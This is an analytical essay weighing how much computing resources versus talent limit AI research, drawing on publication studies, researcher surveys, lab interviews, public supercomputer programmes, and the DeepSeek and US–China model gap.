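*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* covers more conferences but makes fewer adjustments. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted by eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and found 5,889 about foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. These papers grew from 2 per cent of accepted papers to 35 per cent in those three years.

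Among papers on foundation models that gave a number, the median was four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers reported very large numbers. Only 13 per cent of the papers were mainly about pretraining, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. About half focused on using finished models, and most of the others on adapting existing ones. Researchers with modest hardware could therefore publish in the field by choosing questions that didn't require training a model from scratch.

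The study found that citations were only modestly linked to the number of GPUs, and more strongly linked to total throughput (number multiplied by speed). The researchers conclude that access to fast hardware matters more than the number of chips. But unlike Chen and colleagues, they didn't adjust these comparisons for topic or team size.

Chen and colleagues' results don't clearly support that conclusion. When they analyzed the number of GPUs and the hardware generation together, having ten times as many GPUs was associated with an increase of 4.6 percentile points, and having a newer generation with an increase of 4.2 points. Across their other measures of success, the number of GPUs was the more consistent predictor. The two studies cover different conferences and years, and neither shows that buying faster chips would bring a group more citations.

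### Two summaries of one study

In the abstract of *Chasing Compute*, Hao, Huang and colleagues report that more compute was associated with more national funding and more citations. In their summary on the project page, they report a link with national funding and papers' chances of acceptance, but don't mention citations.

The evidence on acceptance is the weaker of the two. Testing whether GPUs help a paper get accepted requires comparing accepted papers with rejected ones, and only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejections. The researchers found about 600 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers. On average these used fewer GPUs and had smaller teams than the accepted papers, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. Larger teams may also write better papers for reasons unrelated to hardware. The result can't support a general claim about all eight conferences.

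Reviewing rules may affect how much compute helps a paper get accepted. COLM, a conference on language models, reminds its reviewers that most researchers don't have large-scale compute. It asks them to take a chance on small experiments, even though some of the results won't hold at larger scale. If reviewers follow this advice, hardware should matter less for acceptance at COLM than elsewhere. Outsiders can't check this without access to the papers COLM rejected.

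### What authors leave out

The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. They recruited them through university email lists and social media and paid them with gift cards, so the sample may not represent the field. The survey is mainly useful for comparing what authors used with what they published.

For 140 papers, the researchers had the number of GPUs from both the paper and its author. The author gave a higher number than the paper in 46 per cent of cases, a lower number in 15 per cent, and the same number in 39 per cent. Some authors explained that they had run experiments that didn't make it into the paper. Others had used several clusters and reported only the one that ran most of the experiments.

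Published compute figures often leave out some of the compute used for experiments. Comparisons between papers would still be accurate if every paper left out the same proportion, but if the proportion varies at random, well-equipped and poorly equipped teams become harder to tell apart and the effect of compute looks smaller than it is.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that only about 16.5 per cent of papers gave the number of GPUs used. The true figure is probably higher, because the language model used to extract this information missed some of it. In the 312 surveyed papers, human readers found the number of GPUs in 172, while the model found it in 116. Chen and colleagues, who used a different language model and a different set of papers, found both the type and number of GPUs in 38.5 per cent.

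### Which errors hide an effect of compute

Missing hardware data could bias the results either way. Compute will look more useful than it is if authors are more likely to mention a large cluster when the work turned out well, and less useful than it is if companies with large clusters keep quiet about successful work. Chen and colleagues found that, among papers on similar topics at the same conference in the same year, industry involvement hardly predicted whether authors reported their GPUs. This makes a large bias from company secrecy less likely, but it doesn't rule out a link between reporting and success.

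Peak hardware is also a poor measure of the compute a team used. Eight GPUs that ran for an afternoon count the same as eight that ran for three months. When Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers by hand, only 38 per cent contained any hint of running time, number of runs or similar details. If half of the variation in measured capability, after the adjustments, were random error of this kind, the true slope would be about 7 points instead of 3.5, though the added R² would still be less than 0.01.

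Paid access to companies' models probably also hides some of the effect. A team may report one desktop GPU after spending tens of thousands of dollars on queries to a model that runs in a company's data centre. If the team's paper does well, it looks like a success with little compute. Teams that use only such models may report no GPU and drop out of the analysis. Chen and colleagues think this affects recent trends more than their citation results, which stop at papers from 2023.

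Looking only at accepted papers also tends to hide an effect. Chen and colleagues could partly test this with 9,917 papers from Findings, a second tier for work that doesn't make the main conference. If selection hid most of the effect, the slope should be much steeper in Findings, which is less selective. It was 4.6 points there and 3.5 in the main conference, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Findings papers have also passed review, so the test misses projects that a lack of chips stopped before anyone wrote a paper.

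Comparing papers within a topic can also miss the benefit of using compute to enter a more popular topic. Work on AI agents and on models that write code used much more hardware than work on grammar or sentiment. Suppose a new cluster lets a group move to a more popular topic, where its papers get more citations but rank no higher among papers on that topic than its earlier work did on the old one. A regression on topic percentiles would show no gain, even though compute brought the group more readers.

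Talent and prestige, by contrast, make compute look more useful than it is, because strong researchers tend to have better hardware and well-known institutions attract citations as well as money. Chen and colleagues adjust for authors' records, which removes some of this bias, but an unknown amount remains.

The largest projects are mostly missing from these data. A company that trains a leading model may publish a technical report outside any conference, or nothing at all. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, 80 were released without their training code. Among teams that do publish, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate from a sample of NeurIPS papers that about 81 per cent of academic teams release the code for a new model, compared with 49 per cent of teams made up only of company researchers.

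Chen and colleagues' slope therefore mainly describes the difference between having a few GPUs and a few dozen. We can't use it to estimate how much a researcher would gain from 10,000. If some discoveries are possible only at that scale, leaving out the companies' projects hides the effect. But adding only the reports companies choose to publish would exaggerate it, because they have little reason to write up a large training run that failed.

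## What researchers say limits them

Publication records leave out projects that researchers dropped for lack of chips, but researchers can report them in a survey. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers in the United States what had held back their work. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) report in *Resource Democratization* that a lack of talent or data limited respondents more than a lack of compute did. In later interviews, people at frontier labs more often named compute.

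### The Georgetown survey

The team collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 3,894 others with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If everyone on the list got an invitation, fewer than 2 per cent replied. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities and 29 per cent in industry.

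Respondents thought of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, and rated how important different factors were to its success. Ninety per cent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important, compared with 52 per cent for "large amounts of compute" and 51 per cent for "unique data".

The wording favours specialised knowledge over compute in this comparison. Almost every successful project needs some specialised knowledge, but the question asked only about large amounts of compute. Someone whose project would have failed without four GPUs could truthfully answer that large amounts of compute were unimportant.

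Asked what they would do first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled, 52 per cent of respondents said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. These answers come closer to showing whether another dollar adds more when a researcher spends it on people or on chips. But hiring adds labour, not necessarily talent, and doubling a small budget may still not pay for a different kind of project.

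Respondents also reported that, in the past two years, they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they were short of compute, and only 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason.

Academics spent less money on compute than industry researchers, but reported about as many GPU-hours for their most demanding project. The amount of compute may still have differed, because an A100 can do more than four times as much work in an hour as an RTX 3090. Academics were also more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Yet they were hardly more worried than industry researchers about the next decade, and according to CSET, most didn't consider compute a major reason to leave for a company. Worry depended more on how much compute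 people used than on where they worked. Heavy users worried most, especially those at universities.

The survey closed in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its answers are a poor guide to how researchers feel today. Foundation models were a niche topic that year, but by 2024 they accounted for about a third of the papers that *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* examined. Many more researchers now work on models they couldn't afford to train, so a new survey might find more frustration about compute. It might also find less, because a group can now start from a finished model instead of training its own.

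### What academics have had since

In Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey of academics, 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. Only 17 per cent trained language models or other large models from scratch, even at sizes below a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues infer that most respondents would run more expensive experiments if they could.

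This small survey may have attracted people annoyed about their hardware. It also had no question about whether respondents would have preferred another colleague to better hardware. *Nature*'s 2024 news report on academics' lack of chips covered the same survey, so it isn't separate evidence.

The team's timing tests help explain the dissatisfaction. The table shows how long each of several machines would take to train the small language model Pythia-1B once and ten times in a row.

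| Hardware | Purchase price | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 109 days | 3 years |
| Four A100s | $85,000 | 18 days | 6 months |
| Two H100s | $60,000 | 16 days | 5 months |
| Four H100s | $130,000 | 8 days | 3 months |

A patient group can complete one run, but testing an idea usually means comparing several, and few students can wait three years for the results. Renting hardware is expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. Eighty-five per cent of their respondents had no cloud budget.

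Academics' access to GPUs also varied enormously. A Swiss respondent expected universities there to share 10,000 H100s, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer.

Newer figures are scarce. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey for academics' access to GPUs, and they called for new surveys and interviews. They also point to the time researchers spend trying to win grants. The US National Science Foundation's funding rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 financial year, which raised the average number of proposals submitted for each one funded from 3.8 to 5.3. Researchers who lack GPUs may therefore also lack the time to raise money for them.

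### Interviews at frontier labs

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the most recent interviews, held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from academia and industry. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated AI research in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One frontier-lab researcher called human time a key constraint on progress today.

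These counts show what people brought up, not how they would rank compute against talent. The interviews also focused less on the interviewees' own projects than on the future of automated research, and some participants had joined because they had published on that subject.

Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was not having enough GPUs, even though Nvidia designs them. Nvidia benefits when people believe GPUs are scarce, but the complaint is plausible. Catanzaro also said the team used AI heavily in its work, so some of the demand may be for inference rather than experiments.

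For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers, three of them from large industry labs. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, although these took little time compared with writing and debugging code. One explained that a poor choice of topic affects everything that follows. Researchers who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, but those who ran large ones described it as a serious challenge, and one of them kept a detailed spreadsheet to organise training jobs.

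*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each employee, giving the company 900 times as much labour while its compute keeps growing at the usual rate. Most said the time needed to run experiments would then be the main constraint, and one said experiments were already waiting for compute.

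The table shows their guesses. The first column of estimates gives the overall speed-up of AI progress, calculated from the shortest period each person considered. The other two give how much faster the experimental part of a project would go with better-designed experiments and with smaller experiments wherever possible.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments |
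|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | Some gain | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 times | 10–15% | 15–20% |

All five expected far less than a 900-fold speed-up, so they clearly thought something other than labour would limit progress. They disagreed about how much more researchers could achieve with the same chips if their judgement were better. One thought competent researchers already choose experiments almost as well as anyone could. Another thought a few experiments probably produce most of the value, in which case choosing more of those would help a great deal.

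The interviewers asked about a list of ways around the compute bottleneck, including better experimental design, skipping any that had already come up, so not all the interviewees thought of better judgement unprompted. The interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought says their views best represent people who expect fast AI progress.

### Guesses about progress with less compute

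A more direct question is how much research would slow down if people lost most of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used answers to this question for AI 2027, a scenario about how AI might develop. They imagined a company where everyone works 30 times as fast but compute stays the same, so researchers have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. They estimated that progress in each of those hours would fall to 22 per cent of its old rate. Overall progress would then be roughly seven times as fast (30 × 0.22).

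Suppose that progress per working hour is proportional to compute raised to some power c. The sevenfold figure then implies:

30 × (1/30)ᶜ = 7

c = ln(30 ÷ 7) ÷ ln(30) = 1.46 ÷ 3.40 = 0.43

With the same researchers but 80 per cent less compute, research would progress at half its old speed, since (1/5)^0.43 is 0.50.

The evidence behind this figure is thin. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 0.6 times their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that frontier research depended more on compute, so they lowered the estimate to 0.4, which they describe as speculation. They then extended it from a tenfold to a thirtyfold cut. The table shows how much the result depends on the number used.

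| Starting point | Implied exponent | Speed with a fifth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Highest answer in the poll: no slowdown | 0 | 100% |
| Median answer: 0.6 times as fast | 0.22 | 70% |
| Adjusted by Kokotajlo and Lifland: 0.4 times | 0.40 | 53% |
| Their sevenfold estimate | 0.43 | 50% |
| Lowest answer in the poll: 0.2 times | 0.70 | 32% |

The same six people expected extra compute to help them much less than losing compute would hurt them. Their median guess was that ten times the compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.07. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer to the same question was between 1.2 and 2 times, probably nearer the top of that range. A single exponent can't describe both a cut and an increase for the Slack group. An exponent may estimate the harm from losing compute reasonably well but greatly overstate the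 benefit of getting more.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

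If the exponent of 0.43 also held for increases, a company of median researchers would need about 70 times the compute to get the same 6.25-fold gain, because 70^0.43 is about 6.2. With a smaller exponent it would need even more. This compares two rough guesses from different people, and no company could hire a whole staff of people like its best researcher. But it suggests that people at frontier labs can complain about a shortage of GPUs and still believe that differences in talent are enormous.

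### Why people may not notice a limit

Academics and lab staff can also both be right about what limits them, because people choose projects that fit their resources. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita explain their results mainly by saying that academics with little compute had already moved into subfields and projects that didn't need much. One respondent to the Georgetown survey wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

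Suppose a university group has four GPUs and can choose between two projects. One needs four GPUs and would produce work worth 6 points on some scale. The other needs 400 and would produce work worth 10. The group chooses the smaller project, which four more GPUs would not improve. If asked in a survey whether compute is holding the project back, the group would truthfully say no, even though a lack of compute kept it from doing work worth 4 points more.

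A lab with 400 GPUs chooses a larger project than a university group with fewer. Its chips are always busy and its researchers wait for results, so they name compute as their main problem. They feel the shortage more than the university group does, even though it hasn't kept them from choosing the better project.

If researchers fit their projects to the hardware they have, that would explain why heavy users worried most in the Georgetown survey. It would also explain the lopsided answers in the Slack poll, since such researchers would lose much from a cut in compute but have little immediate use for ten times as much.

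But researchers who are content with their projects may not have lost anything. The respondent who avoided compute-heavy projects added that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" in other areas. If the best of those are as valuable as anything that needs a large cluster, the researcher has lost nothing. Asking researchers about their current projects can't show whether that is the case.

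### How to ask a better question

A survey could first ask researchers what they would work on if they had all the compute they could use for the next three years. It could then ask what they are working on now, whether the first project would be more valuable, and by how much. To compare compute with talent, the survey would repeat the questions with freedom to hire anyone in place of unlimited compute.

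The survey could also offer each respondent a choice between money for salaries and compute worth the same amount, and vary that amount at random from $20,000 to $20 million. At two dollars per GPU-hour, $200,000 would rent about 11 H100s for a year. Some groups might prefer to hire when the amount is small but choose compute when it is large enough to make a new kind of project possible.

Anyone surveying researchers about losing compute should tell them how long they would have to adapt. Asking about both a sudden cut and one announced years ahead would show how much of the damage researchers think they could avoid by changing what they study.

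Someone who has only ever used four GPUs may find it hard to imagine what they would do with 400, and better survey wording can't make up for that lack of experience. Surveys of people who use public clusters partly avoid this problem, because some respondents have worked both with and without a large allocation.

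## Groups given more compute, and groups denied it

Governments sometimes change how much compute researchers have, by opening a national supercomputer or restricting chip exports, whereas researchers answering a survey can only imagine such a change. If the change is unrelated to the researchers' ability, its effect on their later work is better evidence than a correlation in publication records, because the strongest researchers often have the largest clusters.

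Comparing the same researchers before and after they get more compute can mislead, because their output might have grown anyway. Suppose a university opens a computing cluster, and its output of machine learning papers rises from 100 to 130 a year. If similar universities without a new cluster went from 100 to 120 over the same period, the cluster accounts for only 10 of the 30 extra papers. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that output would have grown by the same amount in both groups without the cluster, which is wrong if the university bought the cluster for a strong team it had just hired.

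### Supercomputer time reduced by a formula

The closest thing to an experiment comes from XSEDE, a programme that gave researchers time on supercomputers across the United States until 2022. Boudou and McKeon (2024) studied its allocations in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*. A committee of about 60 computational scientists judged how much compute each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand exceeded supply, so staff then reduced the recommended amounts using a formula based only on the size of each recommendation and how much of the project's funding came from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Two similar projects could therefore get different shares of what they needed because one applied at a busier time.

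The 711 projects in the study received 90 per cent of the recommended compute on average, but a tenth received 59 per cent or less. After adjusting for the two inputs to the formula and for field and starting year, Boudou and McKeon found that an extra 10 percentage points of the recommended compute led to about 15 per cent more papers. The papers appeared in journals of similar standing, and their average citations didn't change significantly, although each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations. Researchers with more compute also moved towards less popular topics and covered more topics per paper.

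This is a large effect, because going from 90 to 100 per cent of the recommendation means 11 per cent more compute, and the number of papers rose by more than that. This could happen if a simulation that runs out of time produces nothing publishable. But the formula cut large requests more deeply, so the exact figure depends on how well the regression adjusts for project size. The sample also leaves out 230 projects with no traceable paper, though Boudou and McKeon found no sign that projects given a smaller share were more likely to be left out.

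Chen and colleagues found that GPUs barely predict a paper's citations, which is compatible with this result. More compute may let a group write more papers without making the average paper more influential. Many XSEDE users ran simulations in fields such as materials research and biophysics, and those interviewed said that university clusters were too small for their work. A machine learning group whose project already fits on four GPUs would probably gain less from extra compute.

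### Universities' first computers

The arrival of computers at US universities between 1950 and 1970 shows more clearly which fields gain from compute. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) studied it at 184 universities in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*. The machines were so expensive that similar universities often got them years apart. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago did not get one until 1958, when the manufacturer donated it.

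Aldighieri and Malpassi measured how much each subject had relied on manual or mechanical calculation in the early 1940s. They measured the gap between calculation-heavy subjects and others at universities that had a computer, and subtracted the same gap at universities still waiting for one. This removes the effect of anything that helped a whole university, such as a generous donor. After ten years, calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences had gained about 15 per cent in output and 22 per cent in citations per paper relative to other areas. In the social sciences, the gains were 10 per cent in output and 32 per cent in citations per paper.

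Researchers who used computers received 4.3 times as many citations as those who didn't, even after adjusting for other observable differences. That figure is for researchers' citations, while the estimates above are for citations per paper, so they aren't directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that simply comparing users with non-users could be badly misleading.

The gains were largest where scientists already knew what to calculate but lacked the computing power to do it. Lewis Fry Richardson described numerical weather forecasting in 1922, but nobody made it practical until 1950. Compute was the bottleneck there because good ideas already existed. The same may be true of some machine learning ideas that need a large training run, but getting a first computer is a much bigger change than getting a few more GPUs.

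Researchers move between universities, which complicates studies of modern university clusters. *Powering Innovation* used difference-in-differences and found that access to a high-performance computing platform made universities more efficient at innovation, partly by attracting top researchers. Part of the gain is therefore talent that might otherwise have worked elsewhere. The study described in the University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* related universities' research standing to the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, but successful universities can also better afford such machines.

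### Public compute for AI research

Governments now provide clusters specifically for AI. The £250 million first stage of the UK's AI Research Resource paid for two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on the government's first evaluation of the programme, published in November 2026. Researchers at 43 British universities ran 414 projects on the machines. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but the evaluators saw signs that it was starting to hold back demand.

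Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The centre's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, described demand as "pent up" in the university's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Heavy use shows that researchers wanted the chips, but usage figures don't measure how much the chips improved their work.

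About two-fifths of users told the evaluators that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Some might have produced the same things on other hardware, and people who receive a free resource have a reason to praise it. A baseline evaluation mainly records a starting point for later ones. Salmon mentions no completed or planned comparison with rejected applicants.

The same consultancy had earlier evaluated ARCHER2, a national supercomputer for general science. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (2025) estimates a return of £8.30 for each £1 of public money, with a plausible range of £4.60 to £24.10. It compares ARCHER2 with two hypothetical cases, one with no national machine and one in which the previous machine kept running. But 87 per cent of the estimated benefit consists of the wider economic effects of academic research, which London Economics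 calls inherently difficult to value. The estimate is weak evidence about how much compute improves research, though it may help a government choose between investments.

Individual awards can be modest. Under the scheme described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a successful project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, but no money. The full award equals four to five GPUs running continuously for that period, about as many as the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey already had. By their timings for H100s, it is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model about 13 times. This is useful for a first project, but too little to show what a researcher could do with hundreds of GPUs.

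The NSF runs a similar pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). It has supported more than 700 projects in two years, according to Nvidia's figures in AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. Nvidia gives each project it supports the use of at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month, which is about 23,000 GPU-hours with the usual eight GPUs per machine. Nvidia both sponsors the programme and sells GPUs, and the number of projects doesn't measure what they achieved.

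### A fair test of compute awards

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants for AI compute. XSEDE's records can't provide one, because most projects it rejected got compute in a later round. But programmes will probably have to turn more people away. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that the number of researchers who need compute facilities and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

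A programme could build a fair comparison by scoring every application as usual, accepting the best, rejecting the weakest and drawing lots among the rest. Winners and losers in the lottery would then be equally able on average. If officials refused to use a lottery, evaluators could compare applicants just above the cut-off score with those just below it, who should be nearly as good.

Evaluators would need to follow every applicant for several years, including those who published nothing. They would also need to know what hardware the losers got elsewhere, because if most of them rented similar GPUs, the two groups might do equally well even though compute mattered a great deal. Experts could judge the results without knowing who had won.

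The main difficulty is the number of applicants. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs roughly:

n = 16 × (spread of outcomes ÷ size of effect)²

If Chen and colleagues' slope of 3.5 percentile points were causal and each applicant wrote one paper, a lottery that gave winners ten times the compute would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect the effect, given the spread of 29 points. Detecting a 10-point effect would take only about 135 per group. Smaller awards would have smaller effects and require more applicants, so evaluators might learn more from a few hundred large awards than from thousands of small ones.

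A third group could receive the same value as money for salaries. At two dollars per GPU-hour, 100,000 hours are worth $200,000, enough to employ an engineer for perhaps a year. Comparing this group with the one given compute would show which use of the money produced better research.

### Export controls and DeepSeek

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls apply to laboratories regardless of their quality, so they may resemble the natural experiment that the funding programmes lack. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined.

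The best-known evidence that talent can overcome such a gap is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. On some benchmarks it came close to o1, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training o1 took ten times as much. The figure for o1 is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little additional compute for the later stages of training.

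Under the cost formula and assumptions used earlier for H100s, training R1 would cost about $7.5 million. That is cheap for a leading model, but it excludes the company's experiments, staff and failed runs. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the total would be roughly $30 to $80 million. Epoch AI also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

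DeepSeek's researchers did find ways to save compute. One, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. For every earlier token, a transformer normally stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each of many parallel "heads" that draw information from the earlier text. If a layer has 128 heads, and each key and each value contains 128 numbers, the layer stores 32,768 numbers per token. MLA stores one compressed list per token, perhaps a few hundred numbers long, from which the model can reconstruct each head's key and value.

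The other method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Standard methods often train a second network to predict how well an attempt will go, so that the model learns from results that are better or worse than expected. GRPO instead has the model try the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group spread

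If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training can use these values directly, without a second network.

Both methods are good examples of talent saving compute. But DeepSeek published them, so richer companies could use them too. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length would work, while OpenAI had to find that out. R1 shows that a strong team could nearly match a leading model a few months later with perhaps a tenth of the final training compute, but not that the team could have built such a model first.

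### Innovate, copy or distil

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute can generally do what DeepSeek did. A method closes the gap only if it helps labs with less compute more than it helps frontier labs. If both become three times as efficient, the frontier labs still have a tenfold advantage. The article considers three ways labs with less compute might gain more.

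Groups with little compute might invent better algorithms, because a shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for savings, and a small training run costs less if a risky idea fails. But rich labs can test more ideas, pay more for talent and gain more from methods whose benefits grow with scale. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is only limited evidence that compute drives innovation, because those companies also had many of the best researchers, and some of the ideas may not have needed much compute. Still, nothing suggests that poor labs innovate so much faster that they could make up a tenfold gap in compute.

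Poor labs can also copy. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and a successful product shows everyone which approach is worth trying. The best evidence against Epoch AI's scepticism is RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built it within seven months of DeepMind's breakthrough with a similar system, AlphaFold 2, in late 2020. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its detailed architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold appeared.

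RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 per cent, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 V100 GPUs, which Epoch AI converts to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of its estimate for AlphaFold 2. That conversion seems to use the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed. At the same utilisation, the chip's faster circuits for neural networks would give about four times as much compute, more than AlphaFold 2 used. Either way, the gap was far smaller than tenfold, and 64 GPUs are 16 times the typical academic allocation. The case shows that skilled outsiders with comparable compute can quickly reconstruct most of a secret method.

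Copying also takes time, and rich labs copy poor ones too. Even a lab that understood a rival's model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the rival kept working. Rich labs read the poor labs' papers and hire their researchers. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, though this is only word of mouth. MiniMax and Z.ai have still spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, despite copying.

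The third way is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. It mainly helps those who are behind, because the leader has no better model to learn from. It can also be cheap. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. One pass through those examples takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a 32-billion-parameter model, or some $1,400 of H100 time. R1's own training took about 5,000 times as much compute. But the smaller models started from Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pretrained at far greater expense.

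The table gives results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For R1, the size includes only the parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
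| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation preserved performance on MATH much better than on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that it saved orders of magnitude of pretraining compute on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. Its weak guess for a broad set of abilities is also several-fold, based partly on Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only part of its recipe. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind, and a lab still needs its own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills. Frontier labs can refuse to sell access to their best models.

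Suppose distillation helps a poor lab as much as quadrupling its compute would, and doesn't help a rich lab at all, so that a tenfold gap in compute shrinks to 2.5-fold. By Mertens and colleagues' average, if the rich lab's model scored 80 per cent on a benchmark, the poor lab's would score about 64 per cent without distillation and 75 per cent with it. That gain is substantial, but it doesn't show that talent matters more than compute, because much of what the poor lab saves is compute and research that the rich lab has already paid for.

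### The gap during 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had stayed a fairly steady distance behind American ones on its combined index of benchmarks. The gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute hadn't changed much. It thought the performance gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.ai had said that the performance gap might even be widening.

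Other measures soon showed the gap narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents. In September a Mozilla report put the best Chinese open models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper.

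These figures probably reflect real progress, but scores also bunch together near the top of a test. By Mertens and colleagues' average, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 19 percentage points behind when the leader scores 50 per cent, but only 5 points behind when the leader scores 95. Developers can therefore score within a few points of each other despite a very large difference in compute.

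It is also unclear how the Chinese labs caught up. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts thought there were other causes too.

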